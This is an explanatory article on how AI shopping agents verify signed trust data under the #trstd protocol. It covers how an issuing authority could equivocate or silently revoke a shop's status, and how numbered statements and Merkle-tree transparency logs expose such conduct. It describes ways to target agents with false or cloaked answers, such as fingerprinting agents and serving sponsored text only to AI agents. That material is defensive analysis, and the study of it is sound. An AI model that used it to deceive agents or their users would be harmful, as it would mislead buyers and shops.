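# Detecting equivocation and silent revocation in signed trust data for AI agents

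## What does a signature on trust data prove?

A digital signature on trust data lets an AI agent check who issued the data and that nobody has changed them since. Trust data are statements about how reliable a shop, an online service or an AI agent is, such as that someone has verified its legal identity or that it holds a certification. The organisation that issues and signs the statements is the authority, and the shop, service or agent they describe is the subject. AI agents, which browse, compare and buy on a person's behalf, increasingly act on trust data without a human reading them first. The signature does not protect them against the authority itself. An authority can give different agents contradictory statements about the same shop, which is called equivocation. It can also withdraw a shop's status without leaving a record that the shop or outsiders can find, which is called silent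 revocation.

Meta says shopping has been the most common use of its Muse agent so far, with purchases averaging more than $200 (Birch, 2026, *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*). People judge an unfamiliar store by its brand, design and word of mouth. Agents lack those cues, according to the *Protocol Overview* from Trusted Shops, a European company that vets online merchants. The company's open protocol, #trstd, lets agents ask an authority instead.

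In a case from Trusted Shops' *Validation Scenarios*, a user asks a shopping agent for a laptop. The agent finds the best price at www.shop.example.org, a shop it has never dealt with, and asks an authority about the shop before paying. The authority replies that the shop's status is "verified". It also names the German company behind the shop and lists an average rating of 4.2 from 1,247 reviews, a payment-security certification and an ombudsman for disputes. It recommends proceeding, and the agent buys the laptop.

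### Hashes, signatures and keys

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one character gives an unrecognisably different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a hash. Anyone who has the correct hash of a file can therefore check whether a copy matches the original. A hash does not show who made the file, because a forger can alter the file and compute a new hash.

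A digital signature relies on a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Producing a valid signature on a message requires the private key, but anyone with the public key can check it.

#trstd uses a signature scheme with the name Ed25519. It works with points on an elliptic curve, for which mathematicians have defined a form of addition. Take a fixed public point *B*. Adding *B* to itself *a* times gives the point *aB*, which is quick to compute, but nobody knows a feasible way to get from *aB* back to *a*. The private key yields a secret number *a*, and the public key is *A = aB*. To sign a message *M*, the signer derives a second secret number *r* from the private key and *M*, and then computes

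*R = rB* and *S = r + h·a*,

where *h* is a hash of *R*, *A* and *M*, read as a number. (Sums of numbers wrap round at a fixed large prime.) The signature is the pair *(R, S)*, 64 bytes in all. The verifier computes *h* afresh and checks that

*S·B = R + h·A*.

This holds for a genuine signature because *S·B = rB + h·aB*. If someone has altered *M*, then *h* changes and the equation fails. The check takes one message, one signature and one public key. A second message with the opposite content, signed with the same private key, also passes.

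To check a signature, the agent must know which public key belongs to the authority, so the authority publishes a key set, a file at a fixed web address that lists its current public keys, each with an identifier. A signed "verified" from last year still passes the signature check today, so the authority writes an expiry time into each message before signing it.

### How #trstd produces an answer

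Trusted Shops' *Implementations* lists one authority, the company itself, whose service is in production. The project's front page, Trusted Shops' *trstd protocol*, still describes the protocol as work in progress. The details here are from May 2026.

Trusted Shops deliberately chose a single authority. Its design record *ADR-005* (2026) considers three alternatives: several authorities that recognise one another, shops that publish their own claims for outside attestors to co-sign, and a mixture of these. Each would leave agents with more to judge, such as which attestors to believe. With a central registry, an agent trusts one organisation and checking stays simple. The company accepts that this makes the authority a single point of failure for issuing trust data, and it leaves oversight of the authority to arrangements outside the protocol.

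Under Trusted Shops' *Discovery*, an exchange starts with a tag that the shop places in its HTML, containing the authority's web address and the shop's identifier. The agent checks the domain in that address against its allowlist, a preset list of authorities, and sends nothing if the domain is not on it. Otherwise it appends the URL of the page it is visiting and, optionally, its purpose, here "purchase". The agent must take the URL from its own navigation, not from the page. According to Trusted Shops' *Integration Guide*, a fraudulent site could otherwise supply another shop's URL and benefit from its good reputation.

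The agent may also identify itself. Trusted Shops' *Verification API* obliges the authority to answer anonymous requests too, but lets it use an identity, where the agent offers one, for logging, rate limits or tailoring the response. The authority then confirms that the URL belongs to the shop and returns an answer with these fields, all of them under the signature:

| Field | Value in the laptop example | Use |
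|---|---|---|
| `responseId` | a random identifier | reserved for a future log |
| `entityId` | the shop's identifier | names the subject |
| `status` | verified | alternatives: lapsed, revoked, pending |
| `url` | address of the laptop page | ties the answer to a page |
| `context` | purchase | ties the answer to a purpose |
| `timestamp` | 20 March 2026, 10:00 UTC | time of the answer |
| `expires` | midnight that night | end of validity |
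| `signals` | identity, rating, certifications, recourse, contact | the facts the authority vouches for |
| `assessment` | proceed | the authority's optional recommendation |
| `kid` | authority-key-1 | selects the public key |

None of them names the agent that asked.

A signature covers an exact sequence of bytes, but JSON, the text format of the answer, allows the same content to be written in many ways, with fields in any order and optional spaces between them. The authority and the agent therefore both convert the answer to one canonical form. The standard RFC 8785 defines this form by sorting the field names, removing the optional spaces and fixing how to write numbers. Trusted Shops' *ADR-015* (2026) specifies that the authority assembles every field except the signature, converts the result to canonical form, signs those bytes with Ed25519 and attaches the signature as another field.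 The signed part includes the key identifier, so an attacker cannot relabel the answer with another key.

This replaced an earlier plan to use JWS, a general standard for signing JSON data. JWS has several modes, and the specification did not state which one applied, so two developers following it could have produced incompatible signatures. The company also rejected moving the signature from the answer to an HTTP header, because stored or forwarded copies of the answer would then lose it. Trusted Shops' *Test Vectors* gives developers a minimal "verified" answer to test their code against, with its canonical text, the SHA-256 hash of that text (beginning 059a554c) and the correct signature. The hash is only for debugging, since the authority signs the canonical text itself.

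### How the agent checks it

An agent can rely on a signature only if it has the right public key. Each allowlist entry therefore pairs the authority's domain with the exact address of its key set. Trusted Shops' *ADR-009* (2026) rejects a list of bare domains because an attacker who hijacked a domain's DNS records could substitute other keys. It also rejects a list of the keys themselves because every key change would require updating every agent.

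Trusted Shops' *Security* requires agents to fetch the key set again at least once an hour and to treat any key missing from it as revoked. Agents must reject every answer signed with a revoked key, even if the answer has not expired. An authority that discovers a stolen key can therefore remove it from the set, and agents will reject the thief's forgeries within about an hour, without a software update. Removing the key also invalidates the genuine answers signed with it. For a routine change, the authority publishes the new key before using it, preferably 24 hours before, and keeps the old one in the set until every answer signed with it has expired. If the authority itself becomes untrustworthy, it can be removed only by updating the agents' allowlists.

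When the answer about the laptop shop arrives, the agent works through these steps:

1. It looks up the key identifier in the key set. If the key is missing, it refreshes the set once, and rejects the answer if the key is still missing.
2. It removes the signature field, puts the rest into canonical form and verifies the signature.
3. It checks that the expiry time lies in the future.
4. It reduces the URL it sent to scheme, host and path, dropping any query string, and compares the result with the signed `url`.
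5. If it sent a purpose, it compares that with the signed `context`.

The agent rejects an answer if any step fails. If someone between the authority and the agent raises a shop's rating from 2.1 to 4.8, step 2 fails. Step 3 stops an agent from relying on a stored answer that expired 21 hours ago, even when it cannot reach the authority for a fresh one. Steps 4 and 5 guard against an attack that Trusted Shops' *ADR-007* (2026) describes, in which a phishing page at a sub-address of a shop's site could present a genuine signed answer that the authority had issued for a different page of the same site.

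The authority does not sign error messages, so anyone able to interfere with the connection can forge a "not found". The agent must therefore retry after at least a second and prefer a stored, unexpired answer to the error. If it has none, it must record the shop as "trust unknown" rather than untrustworthy.

### What a valid signature establishes

Once every check has passed, the agent knows that the answer was signed by someone who holds the private key to a public key in the authority's set. If the authority has kept that key safe, the signer is the authority. The authority therefore cannot later deny having issued the answer, as Trusted Shops' *Threat Model* notes. But the authority may drop old keys from its set once the answers signed with them have expired, so anyone who wants to hold it to an answer a year later must also show that the key was the authority's at the time.

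The agent also knows that nobody has altered any field since signing, even if the answer passed through caches and proxies that the agent has no reason to trust.

The agent can tell that the answer is still within the validity period set by the authority, which is 14 hours in the laptop example and 24 hours in the interface documentation's example. This period limits the age of the answer but not the age of the facts in it. The authority signed the answer about the laptop shop in March 2026, but it had last confirmed the shop's identity in August 2025 and its certifications in November 2025. The authority also supplies these dates itself, and Trusted Shops lists backdated statements among the threats the protocol does not yet protect against.

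Finally, the agent can verify that the answer concerns the page and purpose in its request, but not that the authority produced the answer for that request. The request contains no random number for the authority to sign and return, so any earlier answer for the same page and purpose will pass until it expires. This makes it possible to store and reuse answers.

### What it leaves open

A signed statement can still be false. If a shop plants fake reviews on a legitimate review platform, the inflated rating reaches the agent with a valid signature. Trusted Shops' *Glossary* says the authority is accountable for the accuracy of the facts it signs, and classes the authority's recommendation as opinion.

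A signature does not prove that the answer is complete. The authority decides which kinds of facts to supply, and the list of facts may be empty even for a verified shop. An agent that sees a rating of 4.2 cannot tell whether the authority also knew of a failed audit and left it out.

A valid signature also doesn't prove that an answer is the latest one. Suppose the authority signs an answer about the laptop shop at ten o'clock and revokes the shop's status at noon. An agent that stored the ten o'clock answer can keep using it until midnight, and every check will pass. Trusted Shops advises developers to store answers until they expire and not to poll for new ones. Each answer's identifier is random rather than sequential, so the agent cannot tell from the stored answer that a newer one exists. Even if the authority removes the shop from its register and returns "not found", the agent must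 prefer its stored answer to the unsigned error. An agent with no stored answer receives only that error, so it has nothing signed to show the shop or anyone else.

The authority can also give different agents different answers. Suppose that at ten o'clock it sends "verified" to the laptop buyer's agent and "revoked" to another agent asking about the same page for the same purpose. Both answers pass every check, since each agent verifies only the answer it receives. Trusted Shops acknowledges that its authority "could issue contradictory signals to different agents without detection". Trusted Shops' *Threat Model Review* repeats this and adds that agents cannot detect silent revocation either.

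The company rates the threat of a compromised, bribed or bad-faith authority as low in severity, and its review concludes that the current security model is sound. That conclusion is fair for forgery and tampering by outsiders, but harder to accept for misconduct by the authority. The company's own design record calls signatures alone sufficient for integrity in transit "but not for governance". The single-authority model makes this problem worse because an agent has no second authority to consult. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda describes the same weakness in central servers that hand out people's encryption keys, where a malicious or compromised operator could give false keys to selected victims with almost no chance of discovery. Trusted Shops plans a public log of all answers but has postponed it, according to its *Roadmap*.

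The two contradictory answers about the laptop shop would still be strong evidence if someone compared them, since the authority could not deny either. But #trstd gives the two agents no way to learn of each other's answers.

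## What are equivocation and silent revocation?

Equivocation means giving different parties contradictory statements where only one statement should exist. The term comes from *Attested Append-Only Memory* (Chun, Maniatis and colleagues, 2007), which described it as "telling different stories to different entities". In one of the paper's examples, two clients share a storage server. The server keeps a log of everything the clients do, and each client checks that its own operations appear in the log in the right order. After the first client makes a change, the server sends the second client a copy of the log that omits the change. The second client finds nothing wrong, because its own operations are all there and every signature is valid. It adds its next operation to the shortened log, and from then on the server keeps two histories. Neither client can discover this until they compare their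 copies of the log.

An authority that issues trust data can equivocate by giving two agents different answers about a shop's status. But an honest authority can also give two agents different answers, so the definition of equivocation depends on when "only one statement should exist".

### Innocent differences

A status can change between two queries. If the authority revokes a shop's status at noon, an agent that asked at 11:59 holds a signed "verified" and one that asked at 12:01 holds a signed "revoked". Both answers were true when the authority signed them. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), an internet standard for public registers of signed statements, defines equivocation as conflicting claims about the statement "at a given position" in the register. An issuer can therefore add a new statement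 about the same product later without this counting as equivocation.

After a status changes, an agent can keep relying on a stored answer until it expires, so two agents acting at the same moment can rely on opposite statuses. The relevant time is therefore when the authority signed each answer, not when the agents used it.

An authority's answers may also differ because agents asked different questions. An agent that states the purpose "purchase" can receive a field indicating whether the shop is safe to buy from, while the field for "inquiry" indicates whether the shop's published information is reliable. An authority can answer yes to one and no to the other without contradicting itself.

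Finally, the authority may reword its recommendation, which #trstd treats as opinion. Two differently worded opinions do not contradict each other, but a dishonest authority could exploit this. The recommendation can be to proceed, take caution or decline, and agents may act on it without weighing the facts themselves. An authority could send "proceed" to one agent and "decline" to another, with the same status and facts, and call the difference a matter of judgement. It could also omit the recommendation for one of them.

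### When two signed answers prove misconduct

Suppose agents A and B ask about the same laptop shop on the same morning and later compare their answers:

| Field | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| `entityId` | the shop's identifier | the same identifier |
| `status` | verified | revoked |
| `context` | purchase | purchase |
| `timestamp` | 10:00:00 | 10:00:05 |
| `responseId` | a random identifier | another random identifier |
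| `kid` | authority-key-1 | authority-key-1 |

The authority cannot deny signing either answer, but it can say it revoked the status at 10:00:03. If A asks again at 10:00:10 and receives "verified" once more, the authority can say it corrected a mistake. The Trusted Shops interface specification does not limit how often a status may change.

The two answers justify an investigation, but they would not prove misconduct even if their timestamps were identical. The authority writes the timestamps itself, a status can change within a second, and a company with several servers can blame one that had not yet received an update. If either agent had identified itself, the authority could also cite its right to tailor responses to identified agents, since the protocol does not specify which parts of a response it may tailor.

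What they lack is a number that both answers share. Suppose the authority divides time into numbered periods of an hour, and every statement it signs names a subject *s*, a period *p* and a status *v*. It also commits to a public rule that it will sign at most one status for each subject and period. Now suppose A and B hold

*(s, p, v, σ)* and *(s, p, v′, σ′)*, with *v ≠ v′*,

where *σ* and *σ′* are the authority's signatures. Anyone can check that both signatures are valid, that the subject and period match and that the statuses differ. If so, the authority has broken its rule, and it cannot explain the difference by a change of status, because the rule allows changes only from one period to the next.

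Such a pair is a proof of misbehaviour, which is a set of signed statements that together show a third party that their signer broke the rules. The third party doesn't have to trust A or B, since neither could have forged the authority's signature. An honest authority is safe from false accusations as long as it keeps its private key secure, because it never signs the second statement. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007) aimed for both properties in *PeerReview*, a system for holding networked computers to account. It irrefutably links any fault that affects a correct machine to the machine at fault, and a correct machine can always defend itself.

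The proof fails if any of its conditions is missing:

- **The same subject.** In #trstd the authority chooses the identifiers. If it could register one shop under two of them, it could revoke one and keep the other verified without contradicting itself.
- **The same number.** Without it, the authority can always say that the status changed.
- **A rule of one statement per number.** Without it, two different statements for one period may be odd, but nothing forbids them.

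#trstd answers name the subject but contain no period or sequence number, and the protocol has no rule of one statement per number. Two conflicting #trstd answers are therefore evidence that someone must interpret.

A sequence number can replace the period number. The authority then numbers its statements about each shop 1, 2, 3 and so on, and can change a status at any time by issuing the next statement. Two different statements numbered 7 about the same shop prove misconduct. But the authority can give B statement 8, "revoked", and keep sending A statement 7, "verified". A's statement is out of date, yet no two statements conflict. With period numbers, A expects a statement for the current hour, so the authority must either sign one that contradicts B's or send A nothing.

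*CTng*, a 2026 design for website certificates by Kong, James and colleagues, divides time into periods. A website's certificate is a statement that a certain public key belongs to its domain, signed by the certificate authority that issues it. Each certificate authority keeps a list with one bit per certificate, 0 for valid and 1 for revoked. Every period, it signs a statement containing the period number, its own name and a hash of the whole list. If it shows two parties lists for the same period that differ in even one bit, the hashes also differ, and the two signed statements prove that it gave out conflicting lists. This works even if the parties were interested in different websites.

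The same principle can show which members of a group equivocated. *IA-CCF* (2021) describes a ledger that several organisations run together. Clients keep signed receipts for their transactions, and anyone can check these receipts against the ledger to identify which machines signed contradictory statements.

### Silent revocation

Revocation is a normal part of an authority's work. #trstd calls a status "revoked" when the authority has withdrawn it, for example because of fraud, and "lapsed" when it has run out.

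Silent revocation, which leaves no record for the shop or outsiders to find, does not require equivocation. Suppose the authority withdraws a shop's status on Friday evening, answers "revoked" to every agent over the weekend and restores the status on Monday. All the agents received the same answer, so comparing their answers shows no conflict. The shop sees only that orders have dropped. It could have found out why by checking its own status with the authority on Saturday, but by Monday the only traces are the signed answers that some agents may have kept, and those agents have no reason to contact the shop. Outsiders cannot tell how many other shops this happened to. Trusted Shops lists mass revocations among the suspicious patterns that others could watch for in its planned public log.

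An authority can also combine equivocation and silent revocation by revoking a status for only some agents. Kong and colleagues describe two such attacks on website certificates. In a "stealthy revocation DoS" (denial of service), a certificate authority falsely tells selected browsers that it has revoked a certificate, so they reject it and the website loses those visitors. In a "Zombie certificate" attack, the authority has revoked a certificate, perhaps because someone stole the matching private key, but tells selected browsers that it is still valid. The thief can then impersonate the website to those browsers. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, prevents neither attack because it records which certificates exist but not which ones their issuers have revoked.

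Both attacks also apply to trust data. In the first, agent B receives "revoked" for an honest shop and buys elsewhere, while the shop checks its own status and receives "verified". This harms the shop, which may notice its sales falling. In the second, the authority has revoked a fraudulent shop's status and tells everyone except agent A, which pays for a laptop that never arrives. This harms the buyer, and the shop has good reason not to report it.

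Until the old answer expires, the authority can carry out the second attack without a new signature by sending A the "verified" answer it signed before the revocation. A server with an outdated copy of the register would send the same answer.

Kong and colleagues use these attacks to distinguish two goals. Guaranteed revocation means that once an honest issuer revokes a certificate, everyone stops accepting it within a fixed delay. Unequivocal revocation means that no attacker, including the issuer, can make some parties treat a certificate as valid while others treat it as revoked. They compare six arrangements, including the two standard ways of publishing revocations and the lists that browser vendors distribute. Only CTng achieves unequivocal revocation, by having independent monitors compare and jointly sign what each certificate authority sends them.

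### Misconduct that leaves no signed evidence

An authority can avoid a proof of misbehaviour by not signing the second statement. Instead of sending B a signed "revoked", it can return an unsigned "not found". If B has no stored answer and is cautious, it will buy elsewhere, and the shop will lose the sale just as it would have after a signed revocation.

B cannot prove to anyone that the error came from the authority. The encrypted connection assured B that it was talking to the right server, but both ends share the same secret keys, so B could have written the message itself. A signature would let B convince others of the message's origin, an ability that *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation* treats as a property in its own right, called transferable authentication.

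For high-value purchases, Trusted Shops forbids agents to conclude from unsigned errors alone that the authority does not know a shop, and advises them to try a second network path. A second path helps against an attacker on the first one, but not if the authority itself sends the false error, because every path ends there. Signed error messages would solve this problem, but the company's roadmap lists them only as an idea, with no design yet.

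The authority can also refuse to answer for reasons the protocol allows. It may limit the number of requests however it chooses, for instance per agent identity or per network address. If an agent identifies itself, the authority must refuse the request when it cannot retrieve the agent's identity document within five seconds. The agent can then ask again anonymously, but it cannot show that its document was available at the time.

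Silence is harder to prove than contradiction, because the accuser may be lying or its connection may have failed. *Polygraph* (2021), a study of accountability in distributed systems, found no general way to obtain definitive evidence of guilt in every system. An earlier general method guarantees only that the other machines will suspect a faulty one forever. Under CTng's rules, a monitor that holds two conflicting signed statements can prove misconduct by itself. But if an expected statement never arrives, *f* + 1 monitors must each sign an accusation, where *f* is the largest number of monitors that the design assumes to be corrupt. This ensures that at least one accuser is honest. CTng's basic version can tolerate eight corrupt monitors, so nine must sign.

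An authority can do wider damage through its key set. Agents must reject answers signed with a key missing from the set, so the authority could serve B a copy without authority-key-1. B would then discard all answers signed with that key, both stored and new. This would affect every shop whose answers were signed with it, so an authority that wanted to harm a single shop would have to sign that shop's answers with a separate key. The specification does not require the key set to be signed, so B again has no proof to show others.

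The reverse trick can defeat a proof of misbehaviour. The authority adds an extra key to the copy of the key set that A receives and uses it to sign "verified", so all of A's checks succeed. When A later presents this answer next to B's "revoked", the third party doesn't find the key in the public set, and the authority denies that the key was ever its own. Numbered statements therefore prove misconduct only if everyone also sees the same keys.

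### Who would do this, and why

Chun and colleagues distinguish between a well-meaning owner whose software an attacker has taken over and an owner who orders the misconduct. A well-meaning owner can install a small trusted component in its own servers to stop hacked software from equivocating. If the owner orders the misconduct, an outside party has to supply that component.

Two conflicting signatures are proof of misbehaviour, but they look the same whether a director ordered them, an employee took a bribe or a thief copied the key. In each case, something has gone badly wrong with the authority's signing, which is reason enough for agents to stop relying on it.

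Trusted Shops' threat model does not mention an authority that acts under a legal order. A court or government agency could order an authority to withdraw a shop's status for agents in one country, or to keep a shop "verified" for a suspect's agent during an investigation. It could also forbid the authority to disclose the order. The law can also prevent others from reacting to an authority's misconduct. According to Kong and colleagues, the EU's eIDAS 2 regulation requires browsers to trust government-approved certificate authorities and limits their ability to remove unsafe or malicious ones. A similar rule for AI agents would limit their ability to remove a bad authority from their allowlists, which is their main defence against it.

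An authority lies selectively to avoid detection. If an authority bribed by a fraudulent shop told everyone that the shop was verified, a regulator or journalist who looked it up would see the false claim. It is safer to send "revoked" to anyone who looks like an inspector and "verified" to shopping agents. An authority that wants to harm a shop on behalf of a competitor would send "revoked" to some buyers' agents and "verified" to the shop itself. A selective lie reaches fewer victims than a general one, so it is most useful when individual purchases are large or the target is a particular person.

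### How an authority could single out an agent

The simplest way for an authority to give different agents different answers is to use the identity that each agent supplies. In #trstd, this identity is a signed token naming a web domain that the agent's operator controls. Trusted Shops advises authorities to log this domain name with each response and sets no limit on how they tailor responses to it. Agents can avoid this by staying anonymous, but the roadmap allows for a future version that requires identification for some or all requests.

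Even anonymous agents send the authority the full URL of the page they are visiting, which may include session identifiers or tracking tokens that identify a particular user. The authority needs only the host and path to confirm that the page belongs to the shop. Trusted Shops advises authorities not to use the rest of the URL for other purposes, but acknowledges that the protocol does not enforce this.

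A website may also be able to identify an agent from its connection. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, built a website that recorded how visitors set up their encrypted connections, wrote and timed their requests, and behaved on the page. A simple classifier using all these features identified six agent systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with 100% accuracy, and also distinguished them from people and conventional crawlers. After only three requests, its F1 score, which reflects both missed and mistaken identifications, was just above 60%.

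A trust authority would find it harder to recognise an agent, because it sees a request for data and never observes the agent using a web page. Kang and colleagues found that Claude and Gemini set up their connections almost identically and differed mainly in how they moved the mouse and pressed keys. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) reports a similar result for seven browsing agents, each run 1,000 times on tasks such as shopping and booking flights. Browser characteristics were of limited use where several agents shared them, while typing, scrolling and mouse movements separated the agents reliably. Both studies identify the product, not the person using it. An authority could probably recognise some products from the connection alone, but to target one user's agent it would need the agent's declared identity, its network address or the contents of the URL.

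### How websites already treat AI agents

Websites already respond differently to visitors that identify themselves as AI agents. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, measured this in October 2026 on 4,705 of the most popular sites. They requested the same pages repeatedly, changing only the line of text that identifies the browser or agent. Requests identified as ChatGPT's page fetcher received the same page as Chrome on 74% of sites, an altered page on 5% and a refusal on 21%. Sites refused requests identified as Firefox in only 0.5% of cases and those identified as an unknown research bot in 5.7%.

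The researchers also had to distinguish deliberate differences in treatment from ordinary page changes, since headlines and advertisements vary from one visit to the next. A plain comparison of two Chrome requests flagged 7.2% of sites, almost as many as a comparison between Chrome and an AI agent. They therefore placed the agents' requests between two Chrome requests, added a third Chrome request at a random point, and counted only differences larger than those among the Chrome requests. This reduced false alarms to 0.9% of sites and still caught 97% of the changes the researchers had planted on test pages. Anyone comparing trust data without period numbers would also have to distinguish deliberate differences from ordinary changes.

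Most of the refusals seem to be aimed at impostors. Anthropic's real page fetcher, which uses published network addresses, received 77% of the pages that sites had refused to the researchers' imitation of it. But 88% of the refusals to AI page fetchers came from sites whose published crawler rules did not exclude those fetchers.

Text written only for AI systems was rare. Chen and colleagues found four sites that added such text to their ordinary pages, three of them to offer documentation or an introduction to it. The fourth, a major news publisher, gave every AI agent a page containing a bank's sponsored text, which browsers and Google's crawler did not receive. The true number may be higher because the researchers could not send requests from the AI companies' own addresses, so they may have missed content that sites reserve for verified agents. The study shows that websites already routinely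 treat agents differently by name, and that servers refuse agents about four times as often as they alter what agents see. It did not cover trust authorities, so its figures do not measure how often authorities equivocate.

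## How does an append-only log make changes visible?

An authority can revoke a shop's status on Friday and restore it on Monday without leaving a trace, because it sends each answer to a single agent and publishes none of them. A transparency log records such events publicly. It is a list to which the operator can only add entries, and outsiders can check that nobody has removed or changed an earlier one. An outsider keeps one hash that covers the whole list, instead of a copy of the list, and the operator has to prove that every later version begins with the same entries.

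The design comes from *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), which specified it for website certificates. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling revised the protocol but kept its method of hashing the list. They noted that the same mechanism could log any other kind of data.

### Building the tree

An operator could simply hash the entire list at once, but anyone who wanted to check one entry would then need all the others. A Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle proposed in 1979, avoids this by hashing the list in stages. Every entry *d* first gets a leaf hash:

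*leaf(d) = H(0x00 ‖ d)*.

Two neighbouring hashes *x* and *y* then combine into a node:

*node(x, y) = H(0x01 ‖ x ‖ y)*.

Here *H* is a hash function such as SHA-256, the sign ‖ joins pieces of data end to end, and 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes with the values 0 and 1. Nodes combine in the same way until only one hash is left, the root hash. If the number of entries *n* is not a power of two, the pairs don't come out evenly. The list therefore always splits after its first *k* entries, where *k* is the largest power of two smaller than *n*:

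*root(d₁ … dₙ) = node(root(d₁ … dₖ), root(dₖ₊₁ … dₙ))*.

The number of entries determines the shape of the tree. Six entries split into four and two, and seven into four and three. The root of a single entry is its leaf hash. Because the shape is fixed, two people with the same list always compute the same root.

The prefix bytes stop a forger from passing off part of the tree as an entry. The hash input for a leaf always begins with 0 and the input for a node with 1, so the two inputs can never be the same. Without the prefixes, a list of four entries would have the same root as a list of two entries, the first made by joining the first two leaf hashes and the second by joining the last two.

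The operator periodically signs the root hash together with the number of entries. This signed statement is called a checkpoint, or a signed tree head in Certificate Transparency. *Transparency Log Checkpoints*, a specification of the current format, puts the log's name on the first line, the number of entries on the second and the root hash on the third, with the signature below. Its example covers 20,852,163 entries in these few lines. Certificate Transparency's signed tree heads also contain the time of signing.

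### A log grows from four entries to six

Suppose an authority's log records changes of status. On Sunday it holds four entries, and on Monday the operator adds two more:

| Entry | Content | Leaf hash |
|---|---|---|
| *d₁* | Tuesday: book shop verified | *L₁* |
| *d₂* | Wednesday: laptop shop verified | *L₂* |
| *d₃* | Friday: laptop shop revoked | *L₃* |
| *d₄* | Saturday: travel agency verified | *L₄* |
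| *d₅* | Monday: laptop shop verified | *L₅* |
| *d₆* | Monday: shoe shop lapsed | *L₆* |

Sunday's checkpoint contains the root *R₄*, and Monday's contains *R₆*:

```
               R6
             /    \
           R4      N56
         /    \    /  \
      N12    N34  L5   L6
      /  \   /  \
    L1   L2 L3   L4
```

The laptop shop wants to show a customer that the log really contains the revocation, *d₃*. The customer has Monday's checkpoint but none of the other entries. The inclusion proof consists of the three hashes that the customer cannot compute from *d₃* alone:

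*(L₄, N₁₂, N₅₆)*.

The customer then works up the tree:

1. *L₃ = H(0x00 ‖ d₃)*
2. *N₃₄ = node(L₃, L₄)*
3. *R₄ = node(N₁₂, N₃₄)*
4. *R₆ = node(R₄, N₅₆)*

If the result equals the root in the checkpoint, the entry is in the log. The entry's position, third of six, determines whether each hash from the proof goes on the left or the right. The checkpoint is already signed, so the proof needs no signature of its own and anyone can deliver it, including the shop or a cache.

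A consistency proof connects two checkpoints. A regulator who kept Sunday's checkpoint wants to know whether Monday's log still begins with the same four entries. From size four to size six, the proof is a single hash:

*(N₅₆)*.

The regulator computes *node(R₄, N₅₆)*, using the *R₄* from Sunday, and compares the result with the *R₆* in Monday's checkpoint.

Now suppose the authority also runs the log and wants to hide the weekend revocation. On Monday it replaces *d₃* with an entry saying that the laptop shop was verified. This changes *L₃*, therefore *N₃₄*, and therefore the root of the first four entries, which becomes *R₄\** instead of *R₄*. The new root is *R₆\* = node(R₄\*, N₅₆)*. To satisfy the regulator, the operator must find some hash *x* for which

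*H(0x01 ‖ R₄ ‖ x) = H(0x01 ‖ R₄\* ‖ N₅₆)*.

The two inputs differ whatever *x* is, because *R₄* and *R₄\** differ. The operator would need two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find such a pair. If the operator instead signed a root that contains the old *R₄*, the consistency proof would succeed, but the operator could not produce an inclusion proof for the altered entry, because only the original *d₃* leads to *R₄*. Deleting an old entry or inserting one between *d₂* and *d₃* fails for the same reason.

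The proof is this short because four is a power of two, so the old root is still a node in the new tree. This isn't the case when the log grows from six entries to seven, so the operator supplies *(N₅₆, L₇, R₄)*. The same hashes must produce both roots, so the regulator first checks that *node(R₄, N₅₆)* gives the old root *R₆*, and then that *node(R₄, node(N₅₆, L₇))* gives the new one.

An append-only log makes changes visible only if someone outside has kept an old checkpoint. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) uses the same kind of tree to record what AI agents do on a person's own computer. Anyone with full control of that computer could stop the software, edit the records and rebuild the tree. The rebuilt tree would be internally consistent, so only a root hash stored elsewhere would reveal the change.

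### What the proofs cost

Each additional level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold but adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. A log with a million entries has 20 levels, so an inclusion proof takes at most 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A consistency proof can take one more hash. For a billion entries, an inclusion proof grows to 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. Zhang measured 448 bytes for a log of 10,000 entries, which matches the expected 14 hashes.

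A simpler design, the hash chain, stores in each entry the hash of the previous entry. It also exposes changes, but a verifier has to follow the chain entry by entry, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the log. This hardly matters for six entries, but with millions, checking the log before every purchase would take too long.

### What formal analysis has proved

Dowling, Günther and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency*, proved four properties of the design. Three protect the public against a dishonest operator:

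- The operator cannot present two different lists of entries for the same checkpoint.
- It cannot present a list for a checkpoint and also prove the inclusion of an entry that is missing from that list.
- It cannot give a valid consistency proof between two checkpoints unless the earlier list is the beginning of the later one.

The fourth protects an honest operator from false accusations. Monitors read the log to look for wrong entries, and a malicious monitor cannot frame the operator for leaving out an entry that the operator had promised to add. Certificate Transparency therefore gives operators the same protection that *PeerReview* sought for honest machines.

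The proofs work by reduction. Dowling and colleagues show how to turn any successful attack on one of the first three properties into a procedure that finds two inputs with the same hash. If finding such a collision is infeasible, so is the attack. The fourth property also requires that nobody can forge the operator's signature. The proofs hold even if the operator did not compute its root hash from a real list, which matters because a dishonest operator could sign any 32 bytes.

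These results concern what different parties can conclude from the same checkpoint, or from two checkpoints joined by a proof. Dowling and colleagues assume that monitors and auditors eventually share all the checkpoints they receive, but don't specify how long this takes. They treat entries as arbitrary data, so the proofs don't show whether an entry is true. They also state that when an operator omits an entry it promised to log, cryptography can make the omission provable but can't prevent it.

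### A promise to log and a proof of logging

When a certificate authority submits a certificate to a Certificate Transparency log, the log's operator immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate to the tree within a fixed period. This period, the maximum merge delay, is usually 24 hours, according to the Certificate Transparency project's website. The delay gives operators time to repair a fault, and because the authority doesn't have to wait for the certificate to be added, a faulty log doesn't hold up the issue of certificates.

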